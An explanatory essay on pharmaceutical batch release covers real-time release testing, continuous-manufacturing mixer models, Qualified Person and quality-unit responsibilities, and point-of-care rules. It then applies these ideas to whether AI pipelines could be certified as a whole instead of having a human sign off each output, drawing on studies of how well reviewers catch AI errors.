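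### Why staying within limits is not enough

A company that has studied how its materials and settings interact can define a design space, the set of combinations it has shown to give acceptable quality. For the dryer described earlier, the permitted temperature might depend on how wet the granules were. Once a regulator approves the design space, the company can adjust its settings within it without seeking approval each time.

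According to *Best Practices for the Development, Scale-up, and Post-approval Change Control*, a batch made within the design space is not necessarily fit to sell. To support real-time release testing, a company also needs suitable surrogates for the affected quality attributes and has to include them in its release specification. This is because a design space covers only the variables that developers thought to study, over the ranges they tried.

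According to Wahlich, companies asked to justify blend uniformity using the rate at which drug entered the process and historical data showing acceptable quality. FDA did not accept this as an alternative to a validated model that quantitatively links material properties and process conditions to the finished product. Historical data is evidence that the process usually works, but it cannot show whether the powder in the current run has mixed badly.

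The European Commission's minimum criteria for RTRT require accurate prediction and scientific evidence. The measurements, together with any other test data from production, must also provide a robust foundation for the release decision. A company with an excellent near-infrared model for drug content could still fail to meet this last criterion if it had no good evidence about dissolution.

The Commission also expects specific training for staff and periodic reviews of whether the strategy still works. The batch certificate lists the approved laboratory method with the entry "Complies if tested". This entry is a prediction about a test that nobody has run, and the company remains responsible for its accuracy.

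### Following powder through a continuous line

In conventional production, staff can stop between steps, take a sample from a container of powder and wait for the result. A continuous line has fewer such pauses. Feeders supply the drug and other ingredients to a mixer at controlled rates, the mixer blends them as they pass through, and the powder moves straight to the tablet press.

A continuous line still makes batches. A company can define a batch by the amount of material going in, the amount coming out, or the running time at a set flow rate, but it must fix the intended size before the run starts. It can make a larger batch by running the line for longer. But long runs can bring problems that did not appear in shorter ones, and EMA mentions powder building up in the equipment and residue fouling the sensors.

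If something goes wrong for half a minute, the company can divert the affected material instead of discarding the whole day's output, provided it knows when that material will reach the outlet. Particles that enter a mixer together leave at different times, so engineers use a residence time distribution, E(t), which is the probability distribution of the time t that a particle spends inside.

To measure this distribution, they add a tracer and record its concentration at the outlet. The tracer has to flow like the ingredient it replaces and must not change how powder interacts with the equipment. Alternatively, they can make a sudden change in the amount of one ingredient. Engisch and Muzzio (2015), in *Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials*, fit the results to a model that treats the equipment as n equal, perfectly stirred tanks in a row:

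E(t) = tⁿ⁻¹ e^(−nt/τ) / [(n − 1)! (τ/n)ⁿ]

Here τ is the mean residence time. With one tank, some powder leaves almost at once and some stays for a long time. As the number of tanks n increases, the particles' residence times become more alike. In the limit, called plug flow, every particle stays for exactly τ.

The concentration at the outlet is an average of what went in at earlier moments, weighted by E:

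C_out(t) = ∫₀ᵗ C_in(t − s) E(s) ds

Engineers can combine the distributions for a mill, a mixer and a press in the same way to trace a drum of raw material to particular tablets.

### Thirty seconds without drug

Suppose that a single well-stirred mixer has a mean residence time of 100 seconds, and that its drug feeder stops for 30 seconds. The other ingredients keep flowing, and the drug is a small enough part of the blend that the total flow hardly changes. During the interruption, the drug concentration at the outlet, as a share of its target, is

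C(t) = e^(−t/100)

It falls below 90% after 10.5 seconds and reaches its lowest point, 74%, at 30 seconds. The feeder then restarts, and the mixer gradually makes up the shortfall:

C(t) = 1 − 0.26 e^(−(t − 30)/100)

The concentration returns to 90% about 125 seconds after the feeder first stopped. If 90% is the lower limit, the company has to divert the powder that leaves between roughly 11 and 125 seconds, so a 30-second fault spoils nearly two minutes of output. At a flow of 20 kg an hour, that would be about 640 g of powder, enough for some 2,500 tablets of 250 mg.

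Engineers would widen the window to allow for uncertainty, as EMA expects. A modest error in the mean residence time does little harm here. If the true value were 90 or 110 seconds, the window would still begin between 9 and 12 seconds and end between 123 and 126. A mistake about the pattern of mixing is worse. In a plug-flow mixer with the same mean residence time, the powder coming out would stay normal for 100 seconds and then contain no drug for 30 seconds. A valve that returned to normal collection at 125 seconds would let through the last five seconds of drug-free powder.

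Laboratory tests on the finished tablets would probably miss a fault of this size. If the line ran for eight hours, the affected tablets would make up 0.4% of the batch, and a random sample of 20 tablets would include none of them 92% of the time. This is why manufacturers may not use an end-product test to release a batch after RTRT has failed.

A company can also miss the fault in its process data if it handles them badly. The missing drug lowers the average concentration over the eight hours by only 0.1%, so EMA wants companies to average over intervals that suit the process. A probe that took a reading every two minutes could also miss the entire drop below 90%.

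Small disturbances may need no response because the mixer smooths them out. EMA describes three cases in which a feeder delivers 20% too much drug. One lasts 40 seconds and leaves the blend within 90–110% of target, so production continues. Another lasts 300 seconds and takes the blend above 110%, so the line diverts material. In the last case, 40-second surges that would each be acceptable alone come too close together for the mixer to absorb. The 100-second mixer would behave the same way. One 40-second surge would raise its output to about 107%, but with only 40 seconds between surges, the third would raise it to 111%. A limit on each disturbance is therefore not enough, and EMA suggests that companies consider limiting how often disturbances occur.

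Manufacturers also need a plan for gaps in the data. A feeder normally controls its rate by tracking its weight as it empties, but during a refill it has to run on screw speed alone. Wahlich passes on advice to complete each refill within ten seconds. In the 100-second mixer, even a total loss of drug for ten seconds would leave the output just above 90%. A near-infrared probe also stops providing data while staff recalibrate it. If the company relies on that probe for RTRT, EMA expects other quality controls to cover any risk from the gap.

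### When powder sticks to the wall

The diversion calculation depends on the mixer behaving as it did when engineers measured it. If powder cakes on the inside wall until it takes up half of the working volume, the mean residence time at the same flow rate drops from 100 seconds to 50. After a feeder stoppage, the output falls below 90% of the intended drug content in about five seconds, but the valve still doesn't divert the powder until 10.5 seconds. For the five seconds in between, the press receives powder with as little as 81% of the intended content.

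In another version, the drug sticks to the mixer wall more readily than the other ingredients do. If 12% of it stays there, the blend leaving the mixer contains only 88% of the target amount. The model still predicts 100% because it calculates the output from the feeder's record, which is accurate, so the company diverts no material. Later, a lump may break off the wall and send a surge of drug into the press, again with no sign of trouble at the feeder.

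The feeder is working properly, so more precise feeder data would not help. The mistake is assuming that what enters the mixer comes out evenly blended. The Newcastle autoclave charts similarly looked normal because the fault was in the thermometer that produced them. A probe between the mixer and the press could detect the low concentration because it measures the powder after the fault has affected it.

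Companies also have to maintain a model as the process changes. O'Connor and colleagues give the example of a new mixer with a different shape. The company could lower the drug concentration by a known amount, then check with HPLC whether the model predicted the result correctly. Changing the model's structure requires more work than adjusting one fitted value. According to Wahlich, changes to a model that strongly affects product quality typically require a submission to the regulator, and regulators had no common standard for them in 2021. Companies would prefer to handle this maintenance within their own quality systems.

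Assumptions are harder to identify in machine-learning models. An engineer can list the assumptions of a stirred-tank model and work out how each might fail. A machine-learning model may have no equations that anyone chose, and O'Connor and colleagues point out that its assumptions are contained in the data used to develop it. Validation must therefore include checking whether those data represent the conditions of use. Their example is a model that predicts the concentration of a protein in a bioreactor a day ahead. They suggest rating the consequences of an error as low because staff confirm each prediction with a laboratory measurement and later controls can catch bad product.

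### The dispute over 21 CFR 211.110

American manufacturing rules require companies to control and test material during production as well as at the end. Under 21 CFR 211.110, they must test or examine appropriate samples of in-process material from each batch. Some companies want to satisfy this requirement on a continuous line by using only a process model to predict that the powder is uniform, without examining the powder.

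FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025) holds that current process models are not good enough to replace measurements from each run. FDA said it knew of no company that had shown that its model's underlying assumptions would stay valid during routine manufacturing and that it could detect if one of them failed. Its example is powder building up on the walls of a mixer, an unplanned disturbance that could let badly mixed powder continue into production unnoticed.

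FDA is flexible about what counts as an examination. Staff do not have to remove any powder, since the agency accepted as early as 1978 that a sampling plan could be a schedule of examinations. An instrument in the line can examine the powder instead. In some cases companies can measure a surrogate, such as the temperature of the air leaving a dryer in place of the powder's moisture content. FDA calls models powerful when companies pair them with measurements like these, and it expects control strategies to rely more on models as the science develops.

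Three industry groups objected in comments quoted by Eglovitch (2025) in *Advanced manufacturing*: PhRMA, which represents large drug companies; BIO, the biotechnology industry's association; and ISPE, a society of pharmaceutical engineers. All three argued that process models alone are enough to predict uniformity. PhRMA said FDA's position contradicts ICH guidelines, which, by its account, credit process models with "superior assurance of product quality". PhRMA and ISPE warned that the exclusion could hold back new manufacturing methods well beyond continuous production. BIO complained that FDA had ruled out a whole class of strategies instead of judging them by science and risk.

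ICH gives qualified support to process controls combined with timely checks on materials. That support doesn't cover a model used without such checks, so the charge of contradiction is weak. In its guideline on continuous manufacturing, ICH treats models as one part of a control strategy and tells companies to understand when a model's assumptions remain valid.

BIO has a better argument. ICH holds that oversight of a model should be proportionate to its risk, and an undetected dip in drug content matters much more for some medicines than for others. But a case-by-case assessment might often reach the same result as FDA's draft. O'Connor and colleagues consider a residence-time model used to divert bad material. They suggest rating its risk as medium because a near-infrared probe confirms the quality of the powder and release tests follow. Without those checks, the decision would depend far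 more on the model, and the company would have to do more to validate it.

The main question is whether anyone can meet FDA's two conditions without measuring the powder itself, and none of the comments that Eglovitch quotes includes a model that does. A company could perhaps weigh the mixer continuously to detect a build-up, but this would be process monitoring, which FDA already allows. The industry's stronger complaint may be about cost. In RAPS's *Industry expert details advantages of continuous manufacturing*, an engineer at Vertex Pharmaceuticals names testing requirements and the business climate as the two factors holding back wider adoption.

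The draft interprets a binding regulation but is not itself binding. FDA still listed it as a draft in early 2026 and does not appear to have finalized it since.

### Approvals so far

FDA approved the first medicine made by continuous manufacturing, Vertex's cystic fibrosis drug Orkambi, in July 2015. In May 2026 an FDA official put the total at 17, according to *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026), which describes them as drugs. *The State of the State* (Van Arnum, 2026) describes them as approved regulatory submissions since FDA began its Emerging Technology Program, in which companies discuss new methods with the agency before applying. The count may leave out some recent tablets, because in 2021 FDA moved continuous direct compression, which turns blended powder into tablets without first forming granules, from that program to ordinary review.

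In an audit, FDA staff compared the six continuous tablet or capsule applications approved as of the start of 2022 with 134 comparable products made in conventional batches. FDA reports that the continuous applications were approved nine months faster on average. *An audit of pharmaceutical continuous manufacturing regulatory submissions and outcomes*, by Fisher, Liu and colleagues, gives a difference of eight months in the mean but only three in the median, which suggests that a few slow batch applications account for much of the gap. Four of the six continuous products also had Breakthrough Therapy status, which speeds up review, and all six applicants had used the Emerging Technology Program.

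The audit is reasonable evidence that FDA does not penalise companies for choosing continuous manufacturing, but it did not examine whether the tablets were better. Inspectors found more process-related problems at the continuous plants before approval, mainly in the oversight of processes and controls. FDA suggests that inspectors may have looked harder at these areas because the plants were new and unfamiliar.

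Companies have also won approval for process models used alongside other controls. *FDA review details use of manufacturing process models in drug applications* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a review in which FDA staff found models in at least 15 approved applications from eight companies between 2012 and 2025. Eleven involved continuous manufacturing. FDA's own specialists sometimes built a second model from the company's experimental data to help assess the first. Ajaz Hussain, a former FDA official, called 15 applications in 13 years progress but "still an outlier".

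Nobody seems to have published a total for products released by RTRT. Wahlich describes the number as limited and gives two examples. EMA approved Orkambi in 2015 with RTRT that included the dissolution of both its active ingredients. In 2017 Janssen and its academic partners applied to use RTRT for the identity, drug content and dissolution of Prezista, and FDA agreed. Wahlich calls Prezista the first American product that a company could release without end-product testing. That is doubtful, because the Gold Sheet's *FDA Approves Real-Time Release NDAs As Agency, Early Adopters Promote PAT* reports two approvals for release on in-process measurements that seem to have come earlier.

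Published accounts of a sensor or calibration model failing in commercial production are also hard to find. Engineers do report equipment faults that monitoring caught. O'Connor and colleagues describe a continuous tablet line where statistical models detected early signs of blocked and torn filters, and of feeders drifting off target, in time for staff to correct them. The lack of published sensor failures is weak evidence that they are rare, because companies investigate them internally and have little reason to publicise them. A sensor that drifted unnoticed would not appear in the record unless something independent exposed it, as the surviving spores did in Newcastle.

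## Why a responsible person still decides on every batch

A company allowed to replace laboratory tests with process data still needs someone to decide whether each batch may be sold. According to the ICH answers that EMA publishes, real-time release testing (RTRT) does not remove that decision or change the manufacturing rules that apply to it. This is why ICH dropped the shorter name "real time release".

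Regulators have therefore been flexible about what evidence they accept, but they require someone to be responsible for the decision. In Europe that is a named individual, and in the United States it is a department.

### The European Qualified Person

*Directive 2001/83/EC* (European Parliament and Council, 2001) is the legal basis for the European system. It requires every licensed medicine manufacturer to have the services of at least one Qualified Person (QP). A QP normally needs a degree from a course of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and at least two years' practical experience with a licensed manufacturer.

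The QP certifies each batch in a register before the company may sell it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), the part of the EU manufacturing guide that covers certification, gives the company that holds the marketing authorisation ultimate responsibility for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime. The QP is responsible for ensuring that each batch was made and checked according to the law, the authorisation and good manufacturing practice (GMP). Until the QP certifies a batch, staff must keep it out of saleable stock, physically or with a validated computer system.

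The QP signs a standard certificate declaring that all manufacturing stages were "in full compliance" with GMP and the authorisation. The certificate does not separately state the condition of each tablet. Even when a laboratory has tested the finished product, the QP is largely vouching for how the company made and checked it.

The Commission lists 21 requirements that QPs must make sure are met, but they may delegate the checking to trained staff or outside parties. For example, the records must be complete, the processes must still be in their validated state, and the results must meet the product's specification or its approved RTRT programme. QPs must personally ensure only that the manufacturing licence permits certification, that the company has met any additional national requirements, and that the register records the certification.

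The duties the QP must perform personally are among the least technical. For the rest, the QP relies on the company's quality system and needs continuing assurance that it is reliable, so much of the QP's judgement is about whether to trust other people's work.

That work may be spread over several sites. If one plant in the EU makes the tablets and another packs them, a QP at the first plant can sign a confirmation for the tablet-making. The QP who certifies the finished batch can then rely on that confirmation and share responsibility under a written agreement, or take responsibility for every stage. If an outside firm has audited a site, the QP must have access to the documents needed to review the audit. Before certifying a batch, the QP should also know the outcome of any audit that critically affects the batch's quality.

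When a medicine is imported into the EU, the QP must ensure that a laboratory in a member state has analysed each batch, including the amount of every active substance, unless the EU has a mutual recognition agreement or similar arrangement with the exporting country. A regulator relies less on a manufacturer's process records when it has not accepted the other country's system for checking them.

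A QP who certifies a batch wrongly can face personal consequences. Under the directive, member states must enforce QPs' duties through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. A state may also provide for suspending a QP as soon as it begins proceedings against them.

These rules will soon change more in form than in substance. The EU published a replacement directive on 3 December 2026, and most of its provisions will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. A compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in February kept the provisions on enforcement and suspension. It added that a suspension covers all the manufacturing authorisations concerned, so a suspended QP could not continue certifying for another client. According to the trade article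 *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, the new conditions for qualifying as a QP are not meaningfully easier to meet.

### The American quality unit

In the United States, the company's quality control unit decides whether to release each batch. Under 21 CFR 211.22, part of the general manufacturing rules that FDA published in 1978, this unit has the authority to approve or reject drug products, ingredients, containers and in-process materials. It must review the production records before the company releases a batch. If it finds an unexplained discrepancy, the company must investigate, even if the batch has already gone out.

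Someone in the unit signs, but the rules do not require that person to hold a particular degree or appear by name on the manufacturing licence. A company can reorganise the work or replace an absent reviewer more easily than a European company can replace its only QP. But responsibility for a bad decision is also easier to spread across a department.

American law can still hold a person to account without having that person sign each batch. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over food exposed to rodents in a company warehouse, under a statute that also covers drugs. Prosecutors had to prove only that his job gave him the authority to prevent or correct the offence, not that he had taken part in it.

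### Two checks on a sterilisation record

For parametric release, the European Commission requires two independent checks of the sterilisation record. A validated computer system may do one if a person does the other, but the Commission's examples do not include computer systems doing both. A batch that passes both checks still needs a certificate from a Qualified Person (QP) before it can be released.

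Two checks can be much better than one. Suppose a computer and a person both check every record, and each misses 5% of the faulty ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.25% of faulty records. But if the person sees the computer's result first and accepts it without looking at the record one time in five, the combined miss rate rises to 1.2%. That is nearly five times as high, even though the computer is no less accurate and neither is the person when they do look.

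The requirement for a second check protects only against mistakes in reading the record. It doesn't help if both checks depend on the same misleading measurement. Two people could have read the misleading temperature charts at the Newcastle hospital carefully and still approved every cycle.

How far manufacturers may use AI in such work is still unsettled. The EU has been drafting Annex 22, which covers AI in medicine manufacturing. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reports that many commenters opposed a blanket ban on technologies such as large language models, and that EMA planned a workshop for late June on whether a risk-based approach would be adequate.

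### What the signer adds

When a batch's measurements are all within limits and it has passed every required test, releasing it seems automatic. A computer could compare the results with the specification faster than a QP and with fewer mistakes. If the QP adds anything, it must be in the batches where that comparison doesn't settle whether to release.

The need for a person's decision is clearest when a batch departs unexpectedly from the approved process. The Commission lets a QP consider certifying such a batch only if the product still meets its registered specifications. The company must investigate thoroughly, correct the cause, assess the risk and conclude that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible.

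Suppose a power cut leaves a batch of damp granules standing for 40 minutes at a moisture level nobody has studied. The finished tablets pass all their tests, but someone still has to judge whether the delay could have started a slow chemical breakdown that will show up only months later, and whether to add the batch to the company's stability programme. The control strategy has no limit for this kind of delay because nobody planned for it.

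When a batch has a deviation, the QP's discretion works mainly in favour of release. A computer that rejected every such batch would be safer for the patients who would have taken those tablets, but it would destroy a lot of good medicine and could cause shortages. The QP is there partly to avoid that waste. This discretion is hard to reconcile with a certificate that declares full compliance, and it gives the company a reason to press the QP for a favourable judgement. Regulators limit the discretion by requiring the product to meet its specifications and by not letting a passed end-product test replace a failed RTRT result.

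A signer can also use information from outside the batch record. Before certification, the QP has to ensure that no current complaint, investigation or recall rules out releasing the batch. In the Abbott outbreak, a batch's sterilisation record could have been perfect while hospitals were already reporting infections from the same product. A person who knew about those reports would have had good reason to hold back the next batch. Software could do the same only if someone had anticipated the problem, connected the software to the reports and specified what it should check for.

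The power to refuse matters most in such situations. A QP can stop a batch because something looks odd, even if no procedure covers the reason. The shiny caps on the unsterilised bottles at Devonport were this kind of clue. People at the factory could have noticed them, but the bottles still went out. Having a person in the process is not enough if that person doesn't look or isn't free to refuse. A QP typically works for the company whose product they may have to reject, but their personal legal duties give them some protection against a manager who wants the batch shipped.

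Liability is a weaker argument for signing every batch. A named signer gives the authorities somebody to pursue and has a reason to be careful. But the authorities can also take away a company's licence or, as *Park* shows, prosecute an executive who never saw the product. These penalties require someone to be answerable for the process, but not to sign every batch. It is also somewhat unfair to punish a QP for a hidden fault in work that the rules allowed them to delegate.

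#### Box-ticking and review by exception

Critics usually object that sign-off becomes box-ticking, which is hard to avoid when serious faults are rare. Suppose one batch in 1,000 has a serious fault and the company's automatic limits and tests catch 99% of those. One batch in 100,000 then reaches the QP with a serious fault and no warning. A QP who certified 500 batches a year would see one about every 200 years. They would get no practice at spotting hidden faults, and their employer could not tell from their record whether they were good at it.

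To focus attention on the batches that need it, many manufacturers use review by exception. Software compares the entries in an electronic batch record with their limits and shows a reviewer only the entries outside them. The reviewer no longer has to read through hundreds of normal values, a tedious task that people do badly.

The weakness of review by exception is that the reviewer sees only what somebody thought to define as an exception. Software that checked only the temperature chart would have reported no exceptions for the Newcastle cycle in which the bottles were too large for the programme. It would have caught the mistake if it had also compared the bottle size with the cycle. A company that reviews this way therefore has to validate its list of exceptions as carefully as its process, and would be wise to have someone read a sample of complete records as well.

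Under this practice a person still decides on every batch, but for most batches they accept a report that nothing unusual happened. That seems defensible, because the signer's judgement is valuable in a small share of cases, and it is better to have time for those than to read every page with equal attention. The case for a responsible person then rests much more on their ability to intervene than on the idea that they have examined everything they sign.

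### Medicines made at the bedside

A conventional medicine typically keeps for two to three years, which the MHRA says leaves a relatively long period for laboratory tests and QP certification. The MHRA's *Human medicines Modular Manufacture and Point of Care regulations 2025* (2025) describes some newer products that do not allow this, including medicines with shelf lives of seconds or minutes and highly personalised ones that staff can make only when the patient is present. A single product might need hundreds of manufacturing sites across the UK.

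The UK brought in rules for point-of-care medicines on 23 July 2025. These medicines can only be made at or near the place where the patient receives them, because of their shelf life, ingredients or method of manufacture or use. Examples include some cell and gene therapies, blood products and medical gases. The licence holder supervises all the sites from one control site and keeps a master file that describes how each one makes and releases the product.

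The rules split the release of a point-of-care product into two stages, as set out in the MHRA's *Decentralised manufacture* guideline on GMP:

- Before the patient receives the product, a designated person at the site assesses the processing records. These cover the critical process parameters, the production conditions and any test results available by then. This person must not have taken part in making the product, and should avoid other conflicts of interest, such as responsibility for the patient's care.
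- After the patient has received it, the QP assesses the full records, any remaining test results and the explanation for every deviation. For unlicensed medicines made under a "specials" licence, to meet a particular patient's needs, a releasing officer does this instead.

The designated person acts on behalf of the QP, who remains responsible for the release of every commercial product. The QP, or the named quality controller under a specials licence, must assess the designated person's competence. If the later assessment of the product finds that it did not meet its requirements, the company treats the case as a recall.

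The QP's assessment comes too late to keep a bad dose from that patient, but it can prompt doctors to watch for harm and lead the company to stop production at a site or correct a fault that affects other sites. The designated person makes the decision that protects the individual patient, and may have to base it on process data, either before laboratory results exist or in place of them.

This is the hardest case for the view that a highly qualified person must approve each batch before release, and the UK has partly given up that view. A local person, whose qualifications the company sets, now makes the urgent decision, and the QP's assessment comes after treatment. The product still can't be released on the machine's data without a person's approval. For products made one at a time, the law also lets the QP ensure that each product, instead of each batch, has been properly made and checked.

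The MHRA expects some patients to use devices that make medicines at home, and suggests that data sent to the control site could contribute to release. Its GMP guideline does not specify who would be the independent designated person when the patient is alone with the device. A remote staff member could do the job, but would depend almost entirely on the device's data.

Companies cannot use the point-of-care route merely to avoid certification. In *Decentralised Manufacturing* (2025), the MHRA explains that a product does not qualify if it needs complex release testing and has a long enough shelf life for the company to do it. Saving money is not sufficient justification either.

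The two-stage release does not apply to every medicine made outside a factory. The same regulations also cover modular manufacture in relocatable units, some of which can travel to a clinic or a military base. Medicines made in these units are not necessarily too short-lived for the normal procedure, so the QP must certify these products before anyone distributes or administers them.

The EU is planning for decentralised sites too. The Council's February compromise text for the new directive would have the QP supervise those sites, visit and audit them regularly, and confirm in writing that they comply with GMP. Much of the QP's work would then be making sure that a network of sites could be trusted.

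### How many units one signature covers

Outside these special cases, a person who signs for a batch is approving many items they have never seen. A continuous line that processes 20 kg of powder an hour would make 640,000 tablets of 250 mg in eight hours, and a QP could release them all with one signature. If the company had approval to run the line for 16 hours as one batch, the same signature would cover 1.28 million tablets.

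Signing a batch is therefore a compromise between approving a process once and approving every item. This is reasonable when the units share a history. The tablets in a batch come from the same materials and equipment under the same controls, so evidence about the run bears on all of them. The Commission extends this reasoning across batches of imported medicines. If a company packs one bulk batch as several finished batches, the QPs certifying them may rely on laboratory tests of the first to arrive, as long as the company can justify this and shows that the samples represent the others.

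Making one release decision for a whole batch fails when its units have had different histories. At Devonport, one decision covered both sterilised and unsterilised bottles. A personalised cell therapy avoids this problem because the batch may be a single dose. The person who releases it then decides on one dose for one patient, but may have little evidence except process data.

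## The case for certifying an AI pipeline instead of signing each output

Under process certification, a regulator or other assessor would approve the whole AI pipeline, meaning the model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, software and checks. The operator could then release outputs on evidence that the pipeline ran as approved. The case for this approach begins with evidence that people who see every output still miss many of the bad ones. A doctor who approves an AI system's prescriptions one at a time may therefore not be a better safeguard than a Qualified Person who releases 640,000 tablets with one signature, even though the doctor sees every prescription.

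Someone who signs 300 outputs in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Like the QP, the signer would get little practice at catching serious errors, because they should be rare.

### How many errors reviewers catch

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the problem. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

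Few working products would be wrong 30% of the time. It isn't obvious which way this biases the result, since readers might be more suspicious when errors are frequent than when they are rare.

Experts in other fields have done about as well as the experienced radiologists. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts said they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. Noticing a problem often did not change what they did next. They revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a wrong output and 17% after a correct one.

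Wrong advice can also leave people worse off than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely but incorrect advice pushed accuracy below the professionals' unaided level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, as it does for anyone with a long queue.

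Some evidence is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with West Point cadets on an identification task. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%. Answering first may protect people from adopting the AI's mistakes, although these figures leave out errors that people missed because the AI had missed them too. Answering first also means doing the whole job by hand, so the AI saves little work.

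The best evidence for human review comes from a randomised trial of AMIE, Google's experimental medical model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning details with no basis in the patient's records, in 6.5% of the model's responses. The cardiologists usually recognised the hallucinations, and those working with the model made fewer errors overall. The 6.5% may leave out hallucinations they overlooked. The trial is still good evidence that specialists can supervise an AI when they concentrate on a difficult case, but it is much weaker evidence that a doctor can do so while clicking through hundreds of routine ones.

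### Errors that survive review

If a fraction e of outputs is wrong and a reviewer catches a fraction d of the wrong ones, the fraction still wrong after review is e × (1 − d). The table applies this to 10,000 outputs. A detection rate of 20% is close to the inexperienced radiologists' result, and 45% is close to the results of the most experienced radiologists and the experts who assessed teaching videos.

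| Outputs wrong before review | Still wrong if reviewer catches 20% | Still wrong if reviewer catches 45% | Still wrong if reviewer catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 400 | 275 | 50 |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 55 | 10 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 5.5 | 1 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

Reducing the pipeline's error rate tenfold removes more errors than any reviewer in the table who catches less than 90% of them. Over 10,000 outputs, a pipeline with a 0.1% error rate and no reviewer lets 10 errors through, while a pipeline with a 1% error rate and a reviewer who catches 45% of errors lets 55 through.

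Reviewers also raise false alarms. Suppose a reviewer objects to 10% of correct outputs, as the experts in *EduPanel* did. At an error rate of 1%, they would make 45 justified objections and 990 unjustified ones per 10,000 outputs. At 0.1%, only about one objection in 220 would be justified. An organisation that gets so many false alarms will probably start to dismiss objections, and will then catch fewer real errors.

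### How reviewing differs from sterility testing

These figures suggest that human review has the same weakness as the sterility test, which regulators let companies drop because it catches so little. The sterility test misses contamination because a laboratory carefully examines only about 20 units from a batch, whereas human reviewers miss errors because they look at every output but examine each one poorly.

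The difference between a sterility test and a reviewer matters most when faults are rare. The rarer the contamination, the less likely a sterility test is to find any. A reviewer who catches 45% of wrong outputs catches 45% of them however rare they are, as long as the reviewer stays attentive. The argument that persuaded drug regulators to give up the sterility test therefore does not apply to reviewing AI outputs. Even a mediocre reviewer can nearly halve the number of people harmed, so a hospital would need a good reason to stop using one.

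The case for certifying an AI pipeline instead of signing each output depends on reviewers having a better use for their time. Suppose a clinic issues 10,000 outputs a month, of which 100 are wrong, and quick review stops 45 of them. The clinic could instead spend the same hours on one output in ten, giving each ten times as long. If this caught 95% of the errors in the sample, the staff would find only nine or ten instead of 45, but they would have time to find out why each had happened. Fewer errors would get through than before if the resulting corrections brought the pipeline's error rate below 0.55%, the rate left after quick review.

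That seems achievable when many errors have the same cause, such as an outdated list of drug interactions, but much less likely when each error is a one-off. Quick review can leave the cause of an error in place for the next patient if the reviewer corrects one bad prescription without reporting it.

#### Checks inside the pipeline

A developer can also automate some of the checking. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), researchers took AI-written drafts about company accounts, put one wrong figure into each, and had an AI model review them. The reviewing model could look up a limited number of lines in the companies' financial statements. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. There were only 25 faulty drafts at each lookup limit, and every error was one that a lookup could expose.

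The result suggests that reviewers may miss errors because they put in too little effort, not because they lack ability. A developer can make the pipeline perform nine lookups on every draft and keep a log to prove it. An employer has no comparable record of how hard a reviewer worked during their 96 seconds.

Automated reviewers also differ in what they miss, so combining them helps. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. All seven missed errors were places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Because Litvak did not measure false alarms, it is unclear whether checking everything the combined systems flagged would be practical.

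### Green's argument for institutional oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has made the best-known argument against relying on a person to check each decision. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot provide the oversight the policies require. A practical reason Green later gave is that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

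Green worries more about what the policies allow institutions to do. A rule that a person must approve every decision gives an agency a "false sense of security" about adopting an algorithm it perhaps should have rejected. If the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the official who approved the output. That official probably had no say in buying the system and no time to question it.

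Green proposes moving the main safeguard to the institution, in two stages. The agency first has to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The public then reviews this justification through a democratic process, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if it gets approval.

This is close to process certification, but Green's test is harder to pass in one respect. A drug regulator assessing a steriliser does not ask whether anyone should sterilise infusion fluids. Under Green's proposal, an agency with an accurate pipeline for deciding parole could still fail at the first stage.

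Green would also let an agency keep a human reviewer if it has evidence that the reviewer helps. That suggests treating the reviewer as one of the pipeline's controls, with a detection rate that the operator measures by adding known errors to the queue. Catching 90% of them would justify keeping the reviewer, but at 20% the operator would need to give the reviewer fewer cases or better tools, or reassign them.

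### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than most governments in letting an AI pipeline act without a signature on each output. The state can suspend some of its rules to let a company test a new technology, and it has done so for three prescribing services. In each, doctors check every output at first and less over time.

| Company | What the AI may do | Before sending | After sending | Later |
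|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common medicines | First 250 requests in each group of medicines | Next 1,000 | Random sample of about 10% |
| Legion | Renew certain psychiatric medicines | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | Prescribe acne treatments from a short list | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | Weekly sample |

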